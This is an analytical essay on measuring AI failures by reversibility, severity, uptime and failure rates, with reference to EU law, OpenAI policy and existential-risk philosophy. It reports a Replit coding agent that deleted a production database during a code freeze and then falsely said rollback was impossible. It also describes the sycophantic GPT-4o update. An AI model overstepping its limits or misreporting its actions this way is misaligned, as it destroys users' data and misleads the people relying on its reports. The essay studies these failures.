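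A wider boundary usually makes a failure look more recoverable because it includes more substitutes for what was lost. If an AI system wrecks a firm's accounts and the firm goes bankrupt, the loss is final for its owners, but its customers can go to a competitor, and a year later the national economy may show no trace of it. This no longer holds when the boundary includes all of humanity, because if everyone dies, there is nobody outside it to repair the damage or take the victims' place.

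Anyone can therefore make a failure look recoverable by drawing the boundary widely enough. A reasonable safeguard is to draw it first around whoever bears the loss, and to report the effect on the fleet, the company or the economy separately. The operator in the example would then report a recurrent event for the fleet and an irreversible one for each victim. It needs the first fact to plan and the second to understand the harm it is planning for.

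### Severity is a separate question

Every combination of reversibility and severity is possible.

| | Minor | Extremely severe |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A chatbot goes down for an hour | A country loses electronic payments for a week |
| Irreversible | A family loses its only copy of a photograph | Human extinction |

Large recoverable disasters nearly always include smaller irreversible losses. After a week without payments, for example, banks can restore every account and card, but someone who could not buy medicine that week may have died. A single label for the whole event would hide such losses.

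Current metrics for AI agents tend to measure severity alone. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an agent has broken a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation) × (average weight of a violation)

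Suppose that two agents each commit a medium-severity violation in 2% of their tasks. Both score 1 − 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.99, even if users can undo all of the first agent's violations and none of the second's. The judge might well rate an irreversible deletion as more severe than a reversible one, but then the effect of reversibility on the score depends on the judge's impression, and readers can't tell from the score which failures were reversible.

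Rabanser and colleagues keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% can still have a high average. The same reasoning supports separating irreversible violations from recoverable ones within the safety score.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Tom's Hardware reports that when asked to score its behaviour, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100 on a "data catastrophe scale".

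Lemkin recovered the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but says he did it "manually". Lemkin's own post is the better evidence because he restored the data himself. The Stack also quotes a description of the rollback feature that covers "any database changes", which contradicts the agent's claim.

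This failure was therefore recoverable, despite the score of 95. Lemkin could restore the lost records with Replit's tools, which had survived. But rolling back a database can itself lose data, because it discards whatever people entered after the point it returns to. A busy shop, for example, could lose its last few hours of orders.

The agent's false report could have turned a recoverable failure into an irreversible one. According to Replit's user guide *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can restore a production database to any point in the last seven days. A customer on that plan who believed a similar report and learned the truth eight days after the failure would have been too late to undo it. Replit also allows only people who can edit the database to restore it, so a colleague with read-only access could notice the mistake but not fix it.

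People should therefore not rely on an agent's claim about whether a failure it caused can be undone. They should try the restoration or ask someone who runs the storage. Fortune reports that Replit responded with changes such as automatically separating development databases from live ones. These changes make a repeat less likely, but they do not affect how to classify the original failure.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

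On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and restored the previous version.

This restored the service exactly to its earlier state. OpenAI still had the old version and controlled the servers running the new one, so it could switch every user back without asking them to do anything. A service engineer could record a failure that lasted a few days and was successfully repaired.

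The boundary matters more here than in the Replit case. Restoring the old model did not undo conversations that had already taken place. A user who resigned from a job or broke off a friendship with the model's encouragement might be able to reverse the decision only with some loss, or not at all. A user who stopped taking an essential medicine could have suffered permanent harm. OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing which users, if any, were in these positions, so the speed of the rollback does not show how much harm remained afterwards. The failure should be classified as recoverable for the service and unknown for the users, with some irreversible losses possible.

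### The release or theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If a company publishes its weights or a thief copies them, the company still has its own copy, but it can no longer decide who uses the model or switch off the other copies.

To regain control of a model's weights after a leak, someone would have to find and delete every copy, including those on disconnected drives, and know that none was left. This might be possible if one thief has one copy and the police seize it within hours. It becomes impossible once the thief passes on a copy that investigators don't know about, and it is almost impossible after a public release. In March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone put the weights on a file-sharing network. Takedown requests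 could remove particular links but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that has lost control of its model's weights can attempt a recall but can't complete it, because other people hold copies. The harm can then only be contained, for example by prosecuting people who misuse the copies or fixing the software flaws that the model could help attackers exploit.

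Spare copies of a model's weights make deletion recoverable, but they don't help with theft and may increase the risk, since each copy is another thing to steal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, lists encryption, monitoring, access controls and approval by several people as protections for unreleased weights. These can prevent or interrupt a theft, but none of them can recover a copy that has already been stolen.

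The harm from leaked weights can fade even if copies remain. Copies of the 2023 LLaMA weights are presumably still in circulation, but far more capable models are now free to download, so the leak gives nobody any advantage today. Stolen weights add risk only while their holder can use them to do something dangerous that other available models would not allow. For a model far ahead of public ones, that could be months or years, which is long enough for irreversible harm. Developers should therefore treat both theft and release as irreversible when deciding how much protection the weights need.

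### Reversibility in European law

Laws and company policies already use words such as "irreversible", usually without specifying for whom or over what period. The AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

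Only the Act's infrastructure clause uses the word "irreversible". Death is always irreversible, but the Act also covers many recoverable harms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, serious harm to health can include a temporary impairment of a bodily function. Permanence is one of several factors in assessing damage to property.

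The infrastructure clause, by contrast, requires both severity and irreversibility, so it excludes even the most severe recoverable failures. A week without electronic payments would surely be serious, but it would fall outside this clause if every account and service then came back. It might still count as a serious incident under another clause. The European Commission confirms that severe disruptions operators have already reported under the EU's cybersecurity rules count as serious incidents under this clause only if they are irreversible.

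The Commission's factors for judging irreversibility cover some damage that can be repaired. One factor is the disabling of a critical node, such as a rail junction or power substation, that nobody can repair or replace "without years-long lead times", so a substation that engineers could replace in three years would qualify. Another is whether the disruption requires rebuilding physical infrastructure. This factor sets no minimum time, so a bridge that takes six months to rebuild could also qualify.

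Contamination of water, soil or air is another factor that also has no specified duration, so it covers both smoke that may clear in a day and groundwater pollution that can last for decades. The factor for records is closer to the definition used here because it covers the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct. However, it sets no deadline for restoring them.

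The guidance is also unclear about who bears the loss. During a three-year wait for a substation, an operator that can reroute power within an hour may lose little, while a town with no other supply may have no power. A workable test would specify the affected people and a period, for example "users of the service cannot get an equivalent one within six months". Regulators could argue about the length of the period, but companies would know what they had to estimate.

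Under the clause, a provider must report an irreversible infrastructure disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. This is the shortest deadline, compared with ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. Two days may be too short to establish whether a loss is permanent, so the Commission accepts an initial report when this is still unclear. This allowance is sensible, given how wrong the first account of the Replit deletion was.

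Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, they have two days to report an irreversible infrastructure disruption and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. These deadlines do not rank incidents by reversibility alone, since stolen weights are much harder to get back than a substation is to replace.

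Article 7 of the Act uses reversibility to help decide which uses of AI are high-risk. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list after weighing several criteria. One is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Under this criterion, harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct or reverse.

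This exclusion removes much of the vagueness, but it also limits the criterion's usefulness. Under the opening conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission may add a use only if it poses a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights, so the harms that qualify a use for consideration are the same ones that the law deems hard to reverse. An unfair rejection that an employer corrects the next morning and one that ends a career would both count as hard to reverse. That may be a reasonable way to protect people whose rights are at stake, but it means the Commission can't use the criterion to separate recoverable harms from irreversible ones among the uses it is most likely to consider.

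The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists difficulty of reversal, along with speed and reach, among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. It covers changes that would take extraordinary effort or resources to remedy as well as those that nobody can reverse. The Code therefore considers the effort and resources needed for restoration, which the Act's definition of a serious incident omits. But it gives no figure for "extraordinary", and a sum that would be extraordinary for a small town might be routine for a national government.

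### OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets company policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI still applied the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further.

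OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", the group it watches most closely, if the risk the capability creates meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that severe harms would be felt immediately or would be "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

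A harm meets this criterion if it is either sudden or irremediable. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage in an afternoon would qualify even if companies rebuilt everything within two years. So would a harm that built up over a decade and that nobody could stop. The criterion excludes only harms that are both gradual and remediable. This is a sensible filter for choosing where to prepare safeguards in advance, because such harms leave time to respond. But readers can't infer from a risk's inclusion on the list that the harm is irreversible.

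The criterion also doesn't specify who would remedy the harm or how long they would have. "Feasible" might mean feasible for OpenAI, for a government or for the whole world acting together. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, a vaccine that arrived after twelve months would be a feasible remedy for people who had not yet caught the disease, but too late for those who had died.

OpenAI made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category partly because it saw a "potentially irremediable" risk in a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration of AI capabilities. This acceleration could lead to losses, including the loss of human control over the system, but faster research is not itself a loss. A full classification would therefore have to name the resulting loss and apply the five questions to it.

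The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk differently. Its examples include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. The definition doesn't mention reversibility, and it puts fifty deaths in the same category as a billion dollars of property damage, even though most of the property can be replaced.

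## Measuring AI failures that can be repaired

Availability, MTBF and MTTR become useful again when people can undo a failure's damage in time. The operator of a chatbot or a coding agent can use them to estimate how much working service customers get, and whether it would be cheaper to improve that by making failures rarer or repairs faster. The operator first has to decide what counts as a failure and when to start timing it, and both decisions are harder for AI systems than for disks.

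### What to record

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure covers both the result and how the system reaches it. For example, an agent fails if it opens a file it has no permission to read, even if it then answers the question correctly. If the agent stops for lack of information and hands the question to a person, that does not count as a failure, even though it leaves the task unfinished.

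Exposure should reflect how much a system is used. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest measuring it in miles for a self-driving car and in number of calls for an algorithm, since calendar time can be a poor guide to either. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls (requests to other programs). If an agent's failures rise from 10 to 15 a month while its tool calls double, its failure rate per call has fallen by a quarter.

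Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure. Hong and colleagues looked at 126 entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents mainly from news reports. They judged that 72 were reliability failures, and 29 of those (40%) involved deaths or injuries. That percentage can't be applied to AI failures in general, because journalists seldom write about chatbot errors that hurt nobody.

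Detection time runs from the failure to the moment somebody notices it. Recovery time, whose mean is the MTTR, includes detection time. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described on its status page a fault that stopped some people from signing in through Apple. The fault began at 00:29 UTC on November 14 and ended 66 hours later. The first public notice appeared at 07:11, nearly seven hours after the start, although staff may have noticed the fault earlier. The *Claude Service Availability Dashboard*, which calculates averages from Anthropic's notices, counts an incident from the "investigating" notice, so it would leave out those seven hours.

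The rollback success rate is the share of attempted rollbacks that restore the earlier state. If a rollback fails and nobody can restore that state another way, a failure that looked recoverable becomes irreversible. The archive agent described earlier crashes once per 500 running hours. If every crash required a rollback and 99.9% of rollbacks worked, the other 0.1% would cause a permanent loss once per 500,000 hours, twice as often as the agent destroys the archive outright.

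Pan and colleagues group these measures under recoverability, one of their six dimensions of AI reliability. The others are:

- consistency, or getting the same result from repeated runs
- robustness, or keeping up performance when the wording of a task or the behaviour of a tool changes
- predictability, or how well a system's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, which combines how often a system violates its constraints with how much harm follows
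- governability, or whether people can audit and constrain the system over time

They consider recoverability and governability necessary for systems that retain memory or act on the outside world, which includes most agents.

### When the repair changes the system

When a technician replaces a failed disk, the new one is built to much the same specification, so the array's earlier record is still evidence of how it will perform. Many repairs to AI systems, however, deliberately change how the system behaves. If an agent deletes the wrong file, staff can restore it from a backup, but the agent may make the same mistake again. To prevent that, they might retrain the model, rewrite the policy that defines what the agent may do, or remove its permission to delete files. Pan and colleagues count all three as repairs, because each is an attempt to correct the cause of a failure, and engineers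 can check whether failures become rarer afterwards.

Each such repair also produces a new version of the system. Retraining can introduce faults unrelated to the original mistake, so 10,000 hours of good service from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. Removing a permission has a narrower effect. If an agent can no longer use the delete command, the old evidence about how well it reads files probably still holds, but it may now fail at tasks that require deletion, or overwrite a file instead. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a model, prompt, policy or tool and retesting the parts it affects. If a system modifies itself, they would treat each update it keeps as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after.

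A company can repair an AI agent often and still collect good evidence about its common failures. If the company retrains the agent every week and runs 100 copies around the clock, each version operates for a total of 16,800 hours. At one failure per 500 hours, the company would have about 34 failures to study. A failure that happens once per million hours would almost never appear before the next version replaced the current one.

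Even for common failures, before-and-after comparisons need more data than one might expect. Suppose an agent fails 12 times in 1,000 task-hours before a policy change and 6 times in the next 1,000. The observed failure rate halved, but if the change did nothing and the failures were independent, the later period would still have 6 or fewer of the 18 failures about 12% of the time.

### Failure rates that change over time

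To follow a system through many failures and repairs, statisticians use recurrent-event models. In the standard one, a non-homogeneous Poisson process, failures arrive independently at a rate λ(t) that may change over time. The expected number of failures by time t, written Λ(t), is the area under the rate curve up to that point, and the chance of exactly d failures is

Λ(t)^d e^(−Λ(t)) / d!

One common choice for the rate is a power law:

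λ(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1), which gives Λ(t) = (t/η)^β

If β is less than 1, failures become rarer with time, and if it is greater than 1, they become more frequent. With β = 0.5 and η = 4 hours, the model predicts 5 failures in the first 100 hours and 10 in the first 400. The average over the 400 hours is one failure per 40 hours, but by hour 400 the rate has fallen to one per 80 hours, so a single MTBF calculated from the full record would make the system look half as reliable as it has become.

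Engineers call this kind of improvement reliability growth. Traditional growth models for software assume that testers will find and fix the faults, so the chance of running without failure approaches 1 as testing continues. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI because an algorithm may contain intrinsic errors that nobody can remove. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that adds two independent Poisson processes, one with a falling failure rate and one with a fixed rate.

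Errors that cannot be removed make a large difference to forecasts. Suppose that removable faults initially cause 10 failures per 1,000 task-hours and that this number halves every month, while irremovable errors cause a constant 1 failure per 1,000 task-hours. The total is 11 at the start, 6 after one month and 3.5 after two, which looks much like a rate that halves monthly. Extrapolating that pattern would give a rate of 0.17 after six months. The actual rate would be 1.16, almost seven times as high, and further fixes could not bring it below 1.

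### Self-driving cars in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode and the backup driver takes over. The companies also report mileage, so researchers can calculate the number of disengagements per mile. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) presents a public repository of AI reliability data that includes these records. Pan and colleagues used the repository to analyse 479 disengagements by four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

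For each company, they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the starting rate and β measures the trend. A negative β means fewer disengagements per mile as the months pass.

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. A faulty software release or a month of bad weather might cause a cluster of disengagements, and ten events with one cause are weaker evidence about a trend than ten independent events. To measure overdispersion, Pan and colleagues divided the squared difference between each month's observed and expected counts by the expected count, added up the results, and divided the total by the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of months). The result, φ, should be close to 1 if the Poisson model is right. If it is larger,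 the standard errors must be multiplied by √φ.

The ranges below are each estimate plus or minus 1.96 of these corrected standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
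| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Its trend was borderline under the plain Poisson model, with an estimate 1.9 standard errors below zero. After the correction, the estimate was 1.3 standard errors below zero, indistinguishable from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement.

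Hong and colleagues had earlier described fitted curves for the same period as showing improvement at Waymo as well as at Cruise and Pony AI. Those curves came from a model of individual vehicles, whereas Pan and colleagues lose that detail by adding up each company's monthly totals. Pan and colleagues' correction also widens the uncertainty without explaining what caused the clusters. Still, these data seem too weak to show whether Waymo improved or stood still, since the corrected range for the change in its disengagement rate over 24 months runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise.

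Failures can also cluster because one causes another. In a 2024 simulation, Fenglian Pan and colleagues injected errors into the modules that a self-driving car uses to detect objects and work out its own position. A model in which an error in one module could trigger errors in others fitted the results better than models that treated the modules as independent. Similarly, an agent that saves a false fact in its memory could fail a dozen tasks because of that one mistake.

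A disengagement is normally recoverable, since a human takes the wheel and the trip continues. Disengagements therefore suit this kind of analysis, but they are a poor guide to deaths and injuries. Disengagement records miss dangerous driving that the backup driver didn't interrupt, and a company could lower its count by telling drivers to intervene less. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

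### Reliability tests for AI agents

AI agents have no comparable public record, so most of the evidence about their reliability comes from tests. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a 20% probability.

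Repeated runs can distinguish between agents that have the same success rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. One that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task scores 0.04. The first is much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Five runs allow only a rough estimate, however. An agent with even odds on every run should score 0, but chance makes some tasks look consistent, and its expected score is 0.2.

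Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and near zero on GAIA, even though accuracy improved considerably. Most models performed well when tools failed, and newer ones gave confidence ratings that better matched their success rates. But results still varied from run to run, and many models did worse when the researchers rephrased a request.

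Safety improved more clearly. The most recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of their remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results cover two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and a language model judged the violations. The results are also becoming dated, since the newest Anthropic model tested was Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic was running Claude Fable 5.2 by November 2026.

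Rabanser and colleagues leave availability and repair time out of their framework because these depend on the infrastructure that runs an agent rather than on its behaviour. That is reasonable for availability but less convincing for repair, because an agent's behaviour can determine whether anyone can undo its mistakes. For example, the owner of a table can easily restore it if the agent made a copy before changing it, but may have no way to restore it otherwise. Pan and colleagues fill this gap by treating recoverability as a separate dimension.

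Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide catastrophic failures. They treat it as a hard constraint instead and examine any decline in it separately. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 each for consistency, robustness and predictability, and 1 for safety, giving an average of 0.85. If the agent then starts causing catastrophic harm in 1% of its tasks, its safety score drops to 0.99 and the average to 0.8475. A drop in consistency from 0.8 to 0.79 would lower the average by the same amount.

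### Two agents with the same safety score

The safety score is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. This score is also an average, so it has a similar weakness.

Suppose agent A gets a refund slightly wrong in 0.4% of its tasks, and staff correct each error the next day. Agent B never makes small mistakes, but in 0.1% of its tasks it permanently deletes a customer's records. With the weights given earlier, 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high, their scores are

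A: 1 − 0.004 × 0.25 = 0.999

B: 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.999

Over 1,000 tasks, A will make about four mistakes, all of which staff will correct, while B has a 63% chance of permanently destroying at least one customer's records. The scores are equal because the highest weight is only four times the lowest, so one permanent deletion counts the same as four slightly wrong refunds.

More realistic weights would help but would not solve the problem. Pan and colleagues also multiply probability by average severity but don't specify a scale, so suppose we measure severity in dollars. Agent A now makes a $1 error in 10% of its tasks, and agent B causes a $100,000 loss once in a million tasks. Both cost an average of 10 cents per task. Over 100,000 tasks, A will cost very close to $10,000, while B has about a 90% chance of costing nothing and about a 10% chance of costing $100,000 or more.

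The average is a fair basis for comparing these agents when the owner is a large company that can replace what it loses, but a bad one when a $100,000 loss would bankrupt the owner. If B's rare error destroys an archive that nobody can replace, the $100,000 is a made-up price, and the result of the comparison depends on who set it.

Testing would probably make B look better than A. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, in which A would commit about 13 violations and B almost certainly none. Pan and colleagues say that agents commonly show this heavy-tailed severity, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Counting archive losses together with crashes in the pooled MTBF obscured them in a similar way.

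The formula works reasonably well when it is applied only to recoverable violations and severity is measured as the cost of repair. An evaluator can then report any irreversible violations separately, with the exposure over which they occurred, instead of weighting them.

### Uptime and average repair time

The most widely published reliability figure for an AI service as a whole is uptime, or measured availability. Over the 90 days to August 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% for its Claude website and 99.46% for its API, the interface that other software uses to reach its models. Those figures mean about 14 and 12 hours of downtime. Anthropic (2026) had reported 98.82% and 99.17% over the 90 days to June 10, so downtime fell by nearly half for the website and by roughly a third for the API. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% for ChatGPT and 99.99% for its APIs between December 2025 and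 March 2026.

These numbers aren't enough to rank the two companies, because they cover different months and the companies may count partial failures differently. OpenAI cautions that its figures combine all models, subscription tiers and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Uptime also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so the service counted as up even while it was running the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

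How a company weights partial failures can greatly change the downtime it reports. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026), which compiles Anthropic's notices, lists 365 hours in June and 63 in July when at least one incident was open. But Anthropic's August figure, which covers both months, implies only about 14 hours of downtime for the website. Most of the open incidents presumably affected only some features or a small share of requests.

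The same two months show how unstable average repair time can be. Pingoru counted 43 incidents in June and 44 in July, but dividing the hours with an open incident by the number of incidents gives 8.5 hours for June and 1.4 for July. This is only a rough substitute for the MTTR, since incidents can overlap. A few very long incidents in June are a likelier explanation for the difference than Anthropic's engineers becoming six times as fast in a month.

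Anthropic's log for November 3–17 is detailed enough to check this. It lists eight resolved incidents, which lasted from 4 minutes to 66 hours. (For two of them, only the times of the notices are available.)

| Incidents included | Average duration |
|---|---|
| All eight | 12.3 hours |
| Without the longest | 4.6 hours |
| Without the two longest | 1.2 hours |

The median incident lasted about 1.7 hours. The longest, the Apple sign-in fault, accounts for two-thirds of the total time, although it mainly affected new accounts on one app. The second-longest, at almost 25 hours, came from a fault at Microsoft that Anthropic could not fix itself. With so few incidents and such a long tail, the standard error of the 12.3-hour average is about 8 hours, so a manager could conclude very little if the average rose or fell by half in the next fortnight.

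The average duration of resolved incidents tends to understate how long incidents last, because long incidents are the most likely to still be open at any cut-off date. When the log ended, a ninth incident, which stopped Claude from joining some online meetings, was still open.

The *Claude Service Availability Dashboard* also gives the 95th percentile, the duration that 95% of incidents do not exceed, and describes it as a better guide to the worst cases than an average. That is true with hundreds of incidents, but with eight, the 95th percentile is essentially the length of the longest one. For a short record, the median, the longest incident and the number still open are more informative.

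If repair has a deadline, the share of failures that people repair in time matters more than any of these measures. With the seven-day backups described earlier, an average recovery time of 12 hours could mean that people never miss the deadline or that they miss it once in every twenty failures.

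## Setting a limit for failures that must not happen even once

A limit on irreversible failures must cap the probability of at least one such failure across all copies of the system in a stated period. If a developer promises "a 1% risk of permanent data loss over ten years" without mentioning copies, the 1% could apply to each customer or to all customers together.

### Turning a total allowance into a rate

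Suppose that N independent copies run all the time, and each has an irreversible failure at a constant rate λ. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is one minus the survival probability of the whole fleet:

P = 1 − e^(−Nλt)

To find the rate that a given allowance permits, solve for λ:

λ = −ln(1 − P) / (Nt)

Allowing a 1% chance of failure over ten years (87,600 hours) limits a single copy to 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or about one per thousand years. The archive agent modelled earlier destroys its archive once per million running hours, almost nine times that limit. If 1,000 copies share the same 1% allowance, each is limited to 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, or about one per million years.

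The allowance covers total exposure, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose a company meets the limit for 1,000 copies running for ten years, but then doubles its fleet every year. Over those ten years the fleet runs for 1,023,000 copy-years instead of the planned 10,000, and the chance of at least one irreversible failure rises from 1% to 64%, even though no copy has become less reliable.

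### Causes that copies share

Copies of an AI model are not independent, because they have the same weights. An input that makes one copy delete an archive will probably make the others do it too. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes on safety systems, presents the usual way to model shared causes. It splits each component's failure rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part βλ due to causes that strike every component at once. The rate of events in which at least one of N copies fails is then

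N(1 − β)λ + βλ

With 1,000 copies that fail independently (β = 0), the rate of a first failure anywhere is 1,000λ. If every failure has a shared cause (β = 1), the rate is only λ, so each copy could have the failure rate allowed for a single copy, 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a given failure rate per copy, shared causes make a first failure less likely but much larger, because all 1,000 archives disappear on the same day. If a single failure anywhere would end the process, its size makes no difference, and assuming independence is the cautious choice.

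Independence is a dangerous assumption for safeguards that back each other up. Take two identical shutdown devices, either of which can prevent a disaster, and suppose that engineers test both at the same regular interval τ. Vatn's formula for the average chance that neither works when needed is

βλτ/2 + [(1 − β)λτ]²/3

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test or an emergency reveals. If λτ is 0.01 and the devices are independent, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. If a tenth of the failures have shared causes, it is about 1 in 1,900, or 16 times as high. Vatn notes that a shared cause doesn't always disable every component, and describes a method that corrects for this in larger groups but makes no difference with two devices.

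Uncertainty about a model's failure rate also applies to all its copies together. Suppose engineers are 98% sure that a model has no hidden flaw that would make an irreversible failure nearly certain within ten years. The remaining 2% chance of such a flaw is enough to put the risk at about twice the 1% allowance, however rarely the model would fail without the flaw.

### Why no constant rate is low enough forever

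At a constant failure rate, the probability of survival falls towards zero over time. A system with exactly a 1% chance of failing each decade has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. A lower constant rate delays failure, but failure is still certain over unlimited time.

To have any chance of never failing, a system needs a risk that keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chances of irreversible failure in successive centuries, each given survival until then. The chance of never failing is

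(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)), so it is zero if the risks have an infinite sum. If the sum is finite, the product is positive, provided that no single century is certain to be fatal. This is because the risks eventually stay below one half, where 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), so the later centuries can't reduce the product to zero.

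The table compares three schedules that all start at 10% per century.

| Risk in successive centuries | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 1,000 centuries | Never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 35% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the century's number) | 74% | 47% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row the risk keeps shrinking, but failure is still certain eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper bound. In the halving schedule the risks add up to 20%, and most of that falls within the first three centuries.

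A constant limit is enough for a product that its owner will retire after ten years. The finite-sum condition matters for arrangements that nobody plans to end, such as permanent reliance on AI systems that could disempower humanity. It applies to the fleet's total risk, which grows with the number of copies. If that number doubles every decade, halving each copy's failure rate over the same period only keeps the total risk per decade constant, and failure is eventually certain.

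### Ord, Thorstad and the time of perils

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's whole long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse with no recovery. He put the total risk over the next century at about one in six, and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten. Ord called this level unsustainable. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. He therefore set the goal of "existential security", in which the risk is low and stays low.

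Many people infer from high estimates like Ord's that reducing the risk now must be enormously valuable. David Thorstad, another philosopher, disputed the inference in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk per century is a constant r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of catastrophe, r, is one in six every century and each century survived is worth v, the expected value of the future is 5v. Removing this century's risk would add exactly v, whatever r is, because the same risk returns in the next century.

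The value becomes astronomical only under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If the risk fell from one in six to one in 10,000 at the end of this century, removing this century's risk would be worth about 1,700v. If the dangerous period lasted another ten centuries, the figure would drop to about 270v. Thorstad examined arguments that growing wisdom, economic growth or the settlement of space would end the danger, and found none of them strong enough to support the hypothesis.

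Both philosophers can accept the same mathematics, but they disagree about whether there is good reason to expect risk to fall steeply and stay low. Anyone who defends a strict limit by pointing to thousands of future generations needs to expect this, because otherwise most of those generations will probably never exist.

### One gambler and many gamblers

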